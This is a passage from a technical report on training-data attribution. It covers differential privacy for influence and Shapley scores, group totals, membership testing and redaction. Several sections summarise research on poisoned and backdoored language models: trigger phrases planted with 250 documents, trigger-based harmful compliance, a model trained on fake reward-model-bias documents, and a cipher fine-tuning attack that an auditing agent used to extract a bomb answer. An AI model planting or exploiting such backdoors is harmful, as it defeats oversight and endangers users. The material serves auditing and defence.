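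Nearly flat directions are common. In a small network that Fu and colleagues trained to recognize handwritten digits, most curvature values lay between −0.01 and 0.01. They also computed the influence of 100 training images on one test image. Most scores were close to zero, with typical sizes around 0.00001, but a few had sizes around 10. The noise has to be large enough to hide those few scores, but ranking the other images depends on tiny differences.

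Damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, doesn't help enough. If some directions have negative curvature, λ must exceed the magnitude of the most negative value, or the sum could still be zero in some direction. The Fisher matrix used in EK-FAC has no negative curvature, so with damping its inverse can enlarge a gradient by at most 1/λ. But λ is typically between 0.1 and 0.001, so the gradient can still grow 10 to 1,000 times. A larger λ would tighten the bound but also remove some of the curvature information that makes the scores accurate.

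The inverse isn't the only thing that needs a limit, since a gradient can itself be arbitrarily large. Clipping shortens any list of numbers v that is longer than a chosen limit γ:

clip(v) = v × min(1, γ/|v|)

Fu and colleagues consider clipping both the training example's gradient and the query's gradient after the curvature correction, each to a maximum norm of γ. The score then lies between −γ² and γ². If γ is small, many of the most influential examples reach the limit, and the auditor can no longer tell which of them mattered a thousand times more than the rest. If γ is large, the outliers keep their scores, but the noise is much larger than the other examples' scores.

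Even with tight clipping, the estimated sensitivity was larger than the average score. By the formula above, the noise at ε = 1 would be at least five times the average score. The noise may hide the outliers too. If the data holder can prove only that a score lies between −γ² and γ², the sensitivity is 2γ² and the noise is almost ten times the largest possible score.

The discussion so far covers releasing a single score. If one record could change every score in a list by as much as it can change a single score, the noise on each score would have to grow with the square root of the list's length. A list of scores for the 2.3 million examples in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data would need about 1,500 times as much noise on each score as a single score released alone.

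### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For training data, the players are the examples and the winnings are the model's performance, such as its accuracy on a test set. Let U(S) be the performance of a model trained on a subset S of the n training examples. The Shapley value of an example z is

value of z = (1/n) Σₖ average of [U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S)]

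where k runs from 0 to n − 1 and the average is over all subsets S with k examples, not including z.

Suppose the data consists of two copies of the same fact, and the model needs at least one of them to answer a question. Removing one copy changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Each has a Shapley value of ½, because a copy adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. This makes Shapley values better suited to data as repetitive as web text. Their disadvantage, apart from the huge number of models to train, is that changing one record can change any other record's score, because each record appears in half of the subsets used to score any other.

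Fu and colleagues measured this effect with a small neural network and a standard set of handwritten digits. They estimated the Shapley values, flipped the label of one training example, estimated the values again and recorded the largest change. The table shows the results for five ways of choosing subsets, and the noise the formula above would require for a single score at ε = 1.

| How the method chooses subsets | Largest change / average score | Noise / average score |
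|---|---|---|
| At random, 5,000 times | More than 100 | More than 480 |
| Random size first, then a random subset | 4.947 | 24 |
| Adding examples in random order, stopping early | 4.699 | 23 |
| Adding examples in random order | 4.597 | 22 |
| Only subsets of one fixed size | 1.009 | 5 |

Another change to the data might have had a larger effect, so these ratios may understate the sensitivity. But part of the measured change probably comes from randomness in the estimates, especially in the first row, since purely random sampling gives unstable values. The last row has by far the best ratio, but its method uses only one subset size and so no longer computes the full Shapley value.

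A data holder could reduce the sensitivity by limiting how many subsets each record may enter, but that leaves fewer subsets for scoring the other records, so the scores get less accurate. In *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation* (2022), Watson, Andreeva and colleagues proposed a private method that assumes a limit on how much one record can change a model's performance. Wang and colleagues consider this assumption hard to verify, and Fu and colleagues say the method's estimates are only about as good as those from purely random sampling.

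### Publishing a list or telling one owner

How much information the noise has to hide also depends on who receives the scores. If a hospital publishes the scores of all its patients' records, the noise has to protect every patient from every reader. If it instead tells each patient only the score of their own record, the noise has to protect only the other patients, because patients already know what is in their own records. Most of Fu and colleagues' analysis concerns this easier case.

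TracIn, the gradient method that uses several checkpoints, works well when each owner learns only one score. It needs a model trained with differential privacy, usually by a method called DP-SGD. At each training step, DP-SGD clips every example's gradient, adds the gradients together and adds noise to the sum. The guarantee covers the whole series of checkpoints, not just the final model. Leaving out the step sizes, the TracIn score of a record z is

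score of z = Σₜ ∇L(query, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

where θₜ are the parameters at checkpoint t. If the query is public and the owner supplies z, the formula uses nothing else except the checkpoints, which are already private. The score reveals no more about the other patients than the checkpoints do, and the hospital doesn't need to add any more noise.

Publishing the whole list is different, because the hospital would have to compute each patient's gradient from the patient's actual record. The noise in the checkpoints doesn't protect this second use of the data. If one patient's diagnosis is badly wrong, for instance, that record will probably have a large gradient and an unusual score, which anyone with the list could notice.

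Most audits need the list, because an auditor looking for the cause of a behavior owns none of the records and wants to compare all of them. Telling owners their own scores is more useful to a publisher that wants to know how its articles affect a chatbot. But the publisher couldn't use TracIn in this form to tell whether the developer trained on a particular article. The formula gives a score for any text, even text that was never in the data, and differential privacy ensures that training on one article hardly changes the checkpoints.

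The privacy of the checkpoints also doesn't extend to methods such as SOURCE and EK-FAC, which go back to the training records to compute the curvature of the loss. Fu and colleagues suggest computing it on public data instead, but leave open whether the scores would be accurate for unusual records.

### How noisy training changes the answers

Fu and colleagues tested private TracIn on an image classifier with about 600,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For each of several test images, they listed the 100 training images with the highest scores. They compared the lists from models trained with noise to those from a model trained with clipping but no noise.

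| Privacy | ε | Overlap of the top 100, TracIn | Overlap, second-order method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 68 | 52% | 39% |
| Medium | 7 | 46% | 41% |
| Strong | 4 | 47% | 41% |

The second-order method, a version of Shapley values computed during a single training run, also takes some curvature into account. Matching about half of the original top 100 is far better than chance, since two random lists of 100 from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would overlap by only 0.2%. But about half of the images an auditor read in the top 100 would still be the wrong ones.

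Oddly, the overlap hardly depends on ε. At ε = 68 the privacy guarantee is practically meaningless, yet half of the list has already changed, and adding much more noise changes little of the rest. Ordinary randomness in training may account for some of the lost overlap, since even two runs without noise can give different rankings. Comparing two such runs would show how much.

The same models did much better at finding mislabeled images. Fu and colleagues scored each image's influence on itself, which tends to be large if the label is wrong. Ten percent of the labels were wrong, and training with noise made detection only slightly worse. The test was fairly easy, because they trained the models on the correct labels and changed the labels afterward. In a real audit, the model would have been trained on the wrong labels.

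The effect of noise on an audit depends heavily on what the auditor wants to know. A mislabeled image's score stands out, so noise can shift it a good deal without hiding the image. But the hundredth and two-hundredth most influential images may have nearly the same score, and a small shift is enough to swap them. An auditor looking for a bad batch can therefore tolerate noise that would ruin an explanation of a single output. Even so, the guarantee for private TracIn doesn't cover a published list of suspected errors, because making the list requires the actual records.

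### Scores that need less noise by design

Wang and colleagues designed a method with low sensitivity instead of adding noise to one with high sensitivity. They started from the nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a new example by a vote among the K most similar training examples. Its Shapley values are easy to compute exactly, without training any models. But one new record can push another out of the K nearest, so the sensitivity of these values is often larger than the values themselves.

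Their version, threshold nearest-neighbor Shapley, lets every training example within a fixed distance vote. If there are none, the classifier guesses. Whether a record votes no longer depends on the other records, and as a result its Shapley value depends only on the record itself and three counts:

1. the number of other records
2. how many of them are within the distance
3. how many of those have the correct label

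Adding or removing one record changes each count by at most 1, so the sensitivity of the three counts together is √(1² + 1² + 1²) = √3. The data holder adds noise to the counts and computes the scores from the noisy counts. If hundreds of records are within the distance, noise of a few units makes little difference.

In the main tests, Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels and tried to find the flipped ones at ε = 0.1, a strong privacy guarantee. The table shows the results for three datasets. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

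| Dataset | Threshold method | Ordinary method | Ordinary method with subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2dPlanes | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Phoneme | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| CPU | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

Subsampling computes the scores on a random 1% of the data, which improves privacy because any given record is usually absent. The threshold method also used subsampling, so the last column is the fairer comparison. The threshold method still performs better on all three datasets, and subsampling makes the ordinary method about 30 times slower. The threshold method did less well when the data had corrupted features instead of flipped labels, with results of 0.65 to 0.81.

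Even if all the other patients at the hospital pooled their scores, they would learn almost nothing more about the last patient, because all the scores come from the same noisy counts. As with private TracIn, though, the guarantee only covers telling owners their own scores. Each score also depends on the owner's actual record, so the hospital can't simply publish them all.

The method's main drawback is that it explains a nearest-neighbor classifier instead of the model under audit. The classifier uses the same data, but a neural network may have learned something quite different from that data. An auditor can use the scores to find records whose labels disagree with those of similar records, which is good evidence of a labeling mistake, but not to learn why a chatbot complied with a harmful request. The method also needs labeled examples and a clean, public test set, and most web pages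 in a pretraining dataset have no obvious equivalent of a correct label.

### Adding the noise earlier

A different approach adds noise to each record's gradients before anyone uses them. In principle, this could protect a published list, because every score would come from gradients that were already private. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Data value estimation on private gradients* that the obvious way to do this fails badly. Shapley values and similar scores require many rounds of training, and each round uses the record's gradient again. To keep ε the same over k rounds, the variance of the noise in each round must grow in proportion to k.

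The noise then has a larger effect on the loss, with a variance that grows with k². Averaging over k rounds divides this variance by k, so it still grows with k. More computation therefore makes the scores worse, whereas averaging over more rounds normally reduces noise.

Zhou and colleagues solved much of this problem by training, in each round, on the average of all the noisy gradients computed so far for each record. Averaging cancels much of the noise, and reusing gradients that are already private doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The average is somewhat out of date, because the gradients come from different models, but it is usually closer to the true gradient than a single noisy one. They also ignore the scores from early rounds, when there are few gradients to average.

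They tested this on handwritten digits with 30% of the labels wrong, at ε = 1. One of the scores was the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every subset equal weight. It scored 0.985 at finding the wrong labels without privacy and 0.532 with ordinary noise, which is close to guessing. Reusing the gradients and ignoring the first 90% of the rounds raised this to 0.827. They relaxed ε to 10 for ResNet-34, a larger image model, because both kinds of noise did too much damage under a stricter guarantee. Fu and colleagues still regard publishing scores for a whole dataset as an open problem, and language models have far more parameters and training examples than the models in these tests.

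### Protecting only the records that get no credit

An explanation can't hide the records it names, so another approach guarantees privacy only for the others. *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (Livni, Moran and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea as counterfactual credit attribution. A system gives an answer and a list of the records that deserve credit. Whenever it doesn't credit a record, its results must be distributed almost as if that record had never been in the data. This rule is ordinary differential privacy for a system that never credits anything, and it requires nothing if the system always credits every record.

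Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, applied the rule to language models that retrieve documents from a store when they answer and found two obstacles. The first is that a model can obey the rule for every token and still break it for the whole answer. They prove this with a toy model that writes two letters and has at most one document in its store.

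The first letter is A with a small probability p, say 1%, and otherwise B, whether or not the document is in the store. After a B, the model always writes A, and it always credits the document if it has it. After an A, a model without the document always writes B, while a model with the document writes B without credit half the time and A with credit the other half. Each step obeys the rule. But when the model has the document, every uncredited answer is AB, whereas a model without the document writes AB 1% of the time and BA otherwise. The answer as a whole breaks the rule because these two distributions are very different.

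The second obstacle is that it can be hard to add credit to an existing model without changing what it writes. Cohen and Zhang prove that, when δ = 0, a program that can only query the model may need a number of queries that roughly doubles with each extra token of the answer, unless it credits some documents much more often than necessary. The proof covers the worst case, so real models may need fewer queries. They leave open how to credit training data for individual answers, which would require a rule that covers both the training and every answer the model gives afterward.

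## What can totals over groups of data answer?

In aggregate attribution, the data holder adds up the scores of all the documents in a group and publishes only the total. An auditor can use these totals to investigate whether a behavior came from a forum, a supplier's code or the preference data, without needing a score for every document. Totals suit differential privacy much better than single scores do, because one document makes little difference to a large total.

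The groups can be sources, contributors, topics, dates or training stages, as long as the data holder knows which documents belong to each. Training stages are the easiest to identify, because each has its own dataset. A classifier can assign topics from the text at any time. For sources, contributors and dates, the developer has to record the origin when the data arrives and keep that record attached while it filters the documents, cuts them into training sequences and perhaps rewrites them with another model. Removing duplicates can also distort the totals. If forty websites reprint a newspaper article and the developer keeps one copy, the credit goes to whichever site that copy came from.

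*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes a tool that stores a compressed gradient for each example during training, along with the file it came from. This added 2.6% to the fine-tuning time of a 1-billion-parameter model and 11.3% to that of a 6.9-billion-parameter one. Nautiyal tested totals by source only on tables such as loan and court records, where the task was to name the source table behind a prediction. On the best of four datasets, the tool's first choice was right 67% of the time, compared with 62% for a simpler method. On another, it did no better than that method.

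### A worked example

Suppose a news archive contributed 100,000 documents with an average influence of 0.002 on some behavior. The data holder clips each document's influence score to between −0.1 and 0.1 and adds up the results. If clipping changes few of the scores, the total is about 200. The total's sensitivity is 0.1, the most it can change when one document is added or removed.

For a single number like this, the usual choice is Laplace noise, which gives differential privacy with δ = 0. Its scale, which is also its average size, is

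b = sensitivity / ε = 0.1 / 1 = 0.1

The chance that the noise is larger than x is e^(−x/b), so the noise exceeds 1 about once in 22,000 releases. The published total will almost certainly be between 199 and 201. If the same noise were added to the score of one typical document, a reader who guessed whether the document's influence was positive or negative would be right 51% of the time.

| Documents in the group | Total influence | Average noise | Noise as a share of the total |
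|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 5,000% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.05% |

The data holder can publish totals for a thousand sources with the same privacy guarantee as for one, provided that each document belongs to only one source. Publishing totals by topic and by date as well puts each document in three totals, which raises its ε from 1 to 3. Doing this for 20 behaviors raises ε to 60, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

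This noise protects each document but not necessarily its author. If one columnist wrote 1,000 of the articles, removing them all could change the total by 100. Protecting the columnist at ε = 1 would therefore require noise of about 100, which is half the total. Protecting the whole archive would hide the archive's effect, which the total is meant to measure.

### If the model isn't fixed and public

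The calculation assumes that the model is fixed and public and that each document's score depends only on the model, the query and that document. A plain dot product of two gradients meets this condition, but EK-FAC and TRAK don't, because the curvature they correct for depends on all the other documents, as Fu and colleagues point out.

Removing one document would change the curvature, which would change all the other scores. Clipping keeps each score between −0.1 and 0.1, so each could move by up to 0.2. The only proven limit on the change in the total is therefore about 20,000, and noise on that scale would be 100 times the total. The real change would probably be tiny, but differential privacy requires a limit that holds for any dataset. To avoid this problem, the data holder could compute the curvature from public data or leave the curvature out, though either may make the scores less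 accurate.

The model also depends on the documents. If the model is treated as public, the guarantee covers only what the totals reveal beyond what the model already reveals. If the guarantee has to cover training too, removing a document means training a different model, which would change every document's gradient. The developer could train the model with differential privacy, and the ε for training would then add to the ε for the totals.

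### Why influence doesn't add up

The effect of removing a group can differ from the sum of the effects of removing its members. In the earlier example, a model fits the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with their mean, and the query is 5. Deleting the 3 lowers the query loss by 0.28 and deleting the 10 raises it by 4.00. These effects sum to a rise of 3.72, but deleting both numbers raises the loss by 5.63. Influence functions, which already underestimate the effect of deleting the 10 alone, predict a rise of only 1.25 for deleting both.

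Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how much this matters on real data. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including hospital records and spam emails. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the predictions fail by choosing examples that were similar or individually influential, then compared each group's summed influence with the effect of retraining without it.

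The sums were often far too small, but they put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. An auditor could therefore have used them to find the groups that mattered most, but not to predict how much the model would change without those groups.

Koh and colleagues explain the underestimates with a simple case, a group that consists of identical copies of one example. Its effect on a prediction is approximately

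actual effect ≈ summed influence / (1 − s)

where s is the share of the curvature that the group supplies in the direction in which it pushes the model. If the group supplies half of the curvature, the true effect is twice the sum, and if it supplies 90%, the true effect is ten times the sum. The share is large when little of the remaining data resembles the group.

This could mislead an auditor who compares sources. The sum would be roughly right for a source whose content appears all over the web, but much too low for a source that nothing else in the data can replace. The replaceable source might therefore rank higher. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets in which the sums gave the wrong order, and some in which the sum had the wrong sign. They couldn't explain why the sums worked so much better on real data.

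They also tested naturally occurring groups. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the summed influence of each worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the effect of removing those examples. The number of examples a worker wrote didn't predict their influence. Workers whose examples improved the model on some genres of text made it worse on others, which wouldn't show in a total over all genres.

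### Corrections for groups

Later researchers have tried to correct the sums. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) estimates the change in the parameters more precisely, which improved the results for linear models. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) instead corrects each example's score for the curvature lost when that example is removed. The corrected scores are still additive, so a data holder can total them in the same way. In logistic regression tests that removed up to 5% of the data, they were much more accurate than ordinary influence scores.

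Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, address the curvature of the query loss. If u is the sum over the group of H⁻¹∇L(z), and K is the curvature of the query loss, their estimate for removing the group from N examples is

change in query loss ≈ (1/N) ∇L(query)ᵀu + (1/2N²) uᵀKu

The first part is the ordinary sum. The second part contains a term for every pair of examples in the group. The term is positive if the two examples push the model in similar directions and negative if they push it in opposite directions. These methods give the following results for deleting the 3 and the 10.

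| Method | Change in query loss |
|---|---|
| Sum of ordinary influences | +1.25 |
| Sum of rescaled influences | +1.67 |
| Ordinary influences plus the pair terms | +2.03 |
| Sum of the two true single deletions | +3.72 |
| True effect of deleting both | +5.63 |

Each correction removes part of the error, but none is adequate when half of a dataset is removed. In more realistic tests, Heo and colleagues removed groups of similar examples, using six combinations of dataset and model, including small neural networks. The rank correlation for ordinary sums ranged from high to almost zero, so Koh and colleagues' good results don't carry over to all models. Adding the pair terms gave the highest correlation in all six cases, improving it by up to 0.67. Basu and colleagues' correction was unstable.

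Interaction between examples also matters when someone uses scores to choose data. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average of 57.3 on seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for a random selection. The researchers attribute the lower average to redundancy among the top examples. Selecting with the pair terms raised the average to 66.9.

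The pair terms make the total harder to publish privately. A document in a group of 100,000 forms a pair with each of the other 99,999, so removing it can change the total by far more than its own score, and the noise would have to grow accordingly. A data holder may therefore have to choose between a total with a good privacy guarantee and one that accounts for redundancy.

### Retraining without the group

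A developer can directly measure the effect of a group of documents, such as those from one source, by training the model again without them. This takes one training run per source instead of one per document, and removing a large source is more likely to have an effect that stands out from the randomness of training. The measured effect also includes all the interactions between documents in the group. Retraining can still miss the influence of a source whose content another source duplicates, since removing either one alone would change little.

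In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how removing a topic from the training data affects a model. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the topic, but the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

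The filtered models still resisted relearning the topic after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about it, which suggests that the knowledge was missing rather than suppressed. The result contrasts with Rosser and Lee's experiment, in which removing the most influential tenth of the fine-tuning data rarely changed a model's habits. One likely reason is that O'Brien and colleagues removed the topic from pretraining as well, so the models could not have learned it at an earlier stage.

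Even a removal test this large doesn't show which documents were responsible. The list of terms was deliberately broad, so the 8.42% included many harmless documents. The researchers also repeated some of the remaining data to keep the number of training tokens the same. They therefore measured the effect of replacing the documents with repeated text, which can differ from the effect of training on less data.

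Removing a group can affect behaviors other than the one under audit. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared removing whole documents with removing only the relevant tokens. When later trained to refuse questions on the removed topic, models filtered by document generalized poorly, while models filtered by token did as well as unfiltered models or better. An auditor who asks for a removal test should therefore specify what to remove and which behaviors to measure afterward.

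A developer with fifty data sources can compute a total for each, then retrain smaller models without the few sources that have the highest totals. This is more practical than repeating a full pretraining run for each source, which few developers would do.

### A few bad documents in a large source

A source's total can look normal even if the source contains an attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, to teach the models to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

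Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar attack that made a model switch from English to German.

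Suppose 250 of the news archive's 100,000 documents are poisoned and each has the highest score that clipping allows, 0.1. They add 25 to the total and the rest add 199.5, so the total is 224.5 instead of 200. An auditor with no clean version of the archive for comparison would have no reason to find this odd. Without clipping, the poisoned documents might stand out more, but the sensitivity would have no limit.

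The total is much more useful to an auditor who already knows the trigger and uses the gibberish as the query. Ordinary documents should have little influence on the gibberish, so a total of 25 with noise of 0.1 would point clearly to this archive. The auditor could then request a total for each half of the archive, keep the half with the higher total, and repeat. After nine splits, fewer than 200 documents would remain, and the combined ε for those splits would be 9.

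This search works only if the poisoned documents are grouped together. If the attacker scattered them at random, each half would contain about 125 of them and neither would stand out. Splitting by contributor or upload date works better if the attacker used one account or added everything in one week, which is another reason to keep good records of where the data came from.

Totals can also hide effects that cancel out. If half of a source's documents have scores of 0.02 and the other half have scores of −0.02, the total is zero, although removing either half might change the model noticeably. Publishing separate totals for positive and negative scores would reveal this without requiring more noise, since each document counts toward only one of them.

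### How exact totals leak

Without noise, the total for a group of one is that document's score, so data holders often refuse to report on groups below a minimum size, such as 100 records. But a reader can get around this rule by subtracting one total from another. Suppose a hospital publishes the total influence of all its 2,000 patients' records and the total for patients under 90. If only one patient is 90 or older, the difference between the totals is that patient's score, even though both groups are large.

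The same thing can happen over time. If one patient withdraws their record and the hospital publishes an updated total for the same model, anyone who saved the old total can subtract the new one to find that patient's contribution. The hospital may not notice the problem, because neither total reveals that contribution by itself.

Laplace noise prevents this if the hospital adds it separately to each total. With a scale of 0.1, the noise in the difference between two totals has a standard deviation of 0.2, while the patient's clipped score is at most 0.1 in size. Privacy losses add up, so the hospital also has to track the sum of ε over everything it publishes and stop publishing when that sum reaches a limit.

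Noise doesn't protect the developer's recipe, because competitors could still see which suppliers mattered most. Replacing the suppliers' names with codes would hide their identities and still let an auditor see whether one supplier dominated.

### Testing for a collection from outside

Even without a developer's totals, a publisher may be able to find out whether the developer trained on its books. Evidence about any one book is usually weak, but evidence from many books can add up. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) presents a method that combines such evidence and limits the rate of false accusations.

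The auditor needs the probability that the model gives to each token of a text, which many chatbots don't provide. The auditor also needs documents that the developer is known not to have used, and a few whose status is known either way. The method has five steps:

1. Split each document into chunks and measure how well the model predicts each one, paying particular attention to the least predictable tokens.
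2. Combine these measurements into one score per chunk, using weights learned from the documents whose status is known.
3. Combine the chunk scores into a document score in a way that lets a few strong chunks outweigh many weak ones.
4. Compare the document scores in the collection with those of unused documents.
5. Shuffle the documents between the two groups many times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

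If such a difference appears in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, the auditor concludes that the collection differs from unused text. To find individual documents, the auditor calculates for each one

p = (1 + number of unused documents that score at least as high) / (1 + number of unused documents)

The auditor sorts these p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which the r-th value is at most r × q/m, where m is the number of documents in the collection and q is the acceptable share of false accusations. The auditor then flags the r documents with the smallest p-values. With 100 documents and q = 10%, the auditor flags 20 documents if the 20th smallest p-value is at most 0.02 and no later p-value meets its own threshold.

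Niu and colleagues tested collections of 30, 50 and 100 documents. The table shows the results when the developer had used half of the collection.

| Collection | Stage | Collections detected | Used documents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | About 75% to 100%, rising with size | Under 10% |
| Synthetic educational text | Fine-tuning | 97% to 100% | Under a third |
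| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning | 100% | About 75% |

The method could therefore often detect that a model had trained on some of the papers, but could rarely identify which ones. Even when the model had trained on every paper, the method identified only 11% to 13% of them. Detection was also much harder when the developer had used only a small part of the collection. When the developer had used a tenth of the synthetic texts, the method detected 9% to 26% of the collections, so a negative result is weak evidence that the developer didn't use the data.

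The limits on false accusations hold only if the unused comparison documents are exchangeable with the unused documents in the collection, meaning that swapping them wouldn't change the odds of any pattern of scores. If this is only approximately true, the limits rise by an amount that depends on the size of the mismatch. In the medical experiment, Niu and colleagues used comparison records with more long answers. With these records, the share of false accusations rose above the 10% limit when the developer had used a tenth of the collection.

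This condition is hard to meet for books. Niu and colleagues tested books only one at a time, not as collections, and treated 105 books from 2021 or earlier as probably used and 60 from 2023 as unused. But new books differ from old ones in their subjects and language, and an old classic may be easier for a model to predict because other texts quote it. The test for collections detects any difference in scores, even if the publisher's books score as less familiar than the comparison books. A publisher would do better to compare its books with similar ones from the same years that the developer is known not to have used, but it may need the developer's help to find them.

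## What can redacted or synthetic examples answer?

A total can show that a news archive influenced a behavior, but someone has to look at examples to learn how the articles relate to that behavior. In redacted attribution, the data holder ranks the original examples as usual, then shows the auditor altered versions of the top-ranked ones. The ranking is as accurate as it would be without redaction, but the auditor has less information for working out why an example ranked high.

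The table lists six forms, starting with the one that removes the least.

| Form | What happens to the original | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Masked names and numbers | Software finds names, dates, addresses and figures | The full text with blanks |
| Short snippets | Software finds the passage that matches a search or scores highest | A few words around that passage |
| Topic or format labels | A model sorts the examples into categories | A label such as "recipe" or "contains a table" |
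| Machine-written summaries | A model reads one example or a whole batch | A few sentences |
| Synthetic look-alikes | A model learns from the originals and writes new text | Invented examples |
| Match counts | Software searches for a term the auditor chose | A number |

The order is only rough. A detailed summary of a patient's file, for instance, discloses more than the label "medical record".

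### Three clues from the auditing game

Only the teams with access to the training data won the 2025 auditing game. Nobody has replayed it with redacted data, so the analysis below uses the published details to infer how redaction would have affected three clues: the roughly 450 fake documents about reward-model biases, the scratchpad tags left in 44 of about 70,000 fine-tuning examples, and a keyword search for "reward model".

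| Form | Fake documents | Leftover tags | Search for "reward model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked names and numbers | Kept | Kept, if the software ignores tags | Works |
| Short snippets | Kept, if they come from the right passage | Kept only in snippets around a tag | Works |
| Topic or format labels | Kept, if the categories are narrow | Lost, unless a label covers stray tags | Works on narrow labels |
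| Summaries of single examples | Kept | May be lost | Works |
| Synthetic text with a privacy guarantee | Probably lost | Probably lost | Probably finds nothing |
| Match counts | Only a number | Only a number, if the auditor knows to search | Gives a number |

Masking would keep the main claims of the fake documents, such as that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. But it would remove the name Carlos Mendoza, which led one team to a fake document, and probably the word "Oxford", which connects the documents to what the model says about an Oxford study. Marks and colleagues had also trained the model to add unnecessary decimals, as in "15.0 push-ups", and to give the atomic number of any chemical element it mentioned, so masking every number would hide these behaviors from the auditor.

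There is some direct evidence about topic labels. Marks and colleagues grouped similar pretraining documents and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet name and describe each group from ten samples. With 200 groups, none was about the fake documents. With 1,000 groups, one was called "Research documenting systematic biases in AI reward model preferences", and its description mentioned the Oxford study. Only one in 10,000 documents was fake, but an auditor could have found this clue by reading 1,000 names. However, the researchers already knew what to look for, and they judged that the labels alone wouldn't have been enough to win the game.

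The leftover tags appeared in 0.06% of the fine-tuning examples. Grouping the examples by topic would probably not have isolated them, and a summary of the whole dataset would probably have left them out, but a summary of one affected example might have been enough. One team started the model's answers with the tag to draw out more odd behavior. Marks and colleagues say that other tag names would have worked too, so the team only needed to know that some examples contained private notes.

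Match counts would have helped only an auditor who already had a suspicion. A search of the fine-tuning data for "scratchpad" would have found the 44 examples, and noise of about 1 would hardly have changed the count. But no team had a reason to run that search at the start. The count for "reward model" is hard to interpret because genuine documents discuss reward models too. About half of the pretraining documents containing "AI model" were fake, compared with fewer than 1 in 400 of those containing both "movie" and "recommend". An auditor would soon notice this difference by reading the matches, but not from the counts alone. Counting documents that contain both "reward model" and "chocolate" would be more informative, but only an auditor who had already connected the two would think of it.

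### What redaction destroys

Redaction tends to preserve an example's subject matter but remove exact strings, formatting faults, triggers and mismatches between the example's parts, unless its designer knows to keep them. For instance, translated prompts probably taught Claude Opus 4.6 to answer in Russian, but an English summary of each prompt and its response would hide the mismatch in language. Similarly, a summary of OLMo 2's mislabeled pairs would hide the error if it described both responses without saying which one was labeled as preferred.

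An auditor may need the exact text of training examples to test a model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), an AI agent looked for attacks hidden in fine-tuning data. One attack taught a model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from three training examples, used it to ask how to make a bomb, and got a harmful answer in the same cipher. A summary saying that some examples were in cipher would have raised suspicion, but the agent couldn't have used it to write the question.

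Labels can record problems in how training examples are worded or formatted, if they are designed to. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviors that models learn from accidental patterns in their data. For instance, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 says that this is incorrect and then gives 13 as the correct answer. The researchers describe prompts with short machine-written labels that cover wording as well as topic, such as whether the prompt restricts the format of the answer. They traced many failures of Tülu 3, an open model, to identifiable patterns in its training data, but they had all of that data and didn't have to rely on labels alone.

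The data holder usually chooses what to remove, and may have a reason to remove the evidence. A developer that masks supplier names as trade secrets could be hiding the name of a publisher whose archive it copied. Agreeing on the rules beforehand would help, as it would with the choice of attribution method, but it wouldn't prove that the data holder followed them. Even an honest data holder can remove something important without realizing it matters. The organizers of the auditing game, for example, had meant to delete the scratchpad notes.

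### Can people still be identified?

Masking names doesn't reliably hide who a text is about. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested this with 822 invented interviews about work, each based on public information about a real person but containing no personal names. Language models tried to identify the people, in most cases using web search, and the five best setups each succeeded on 47% to 48% of the interviews.

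Wen and Li then altered 143 interviews that at least one of twelve attackers had identified. The table shows the twelve attackers' average success rate.

| Change to the interviews | Characters changed | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask named items, such as organizations and places | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask named items, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a trained model flags as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
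| Replace identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

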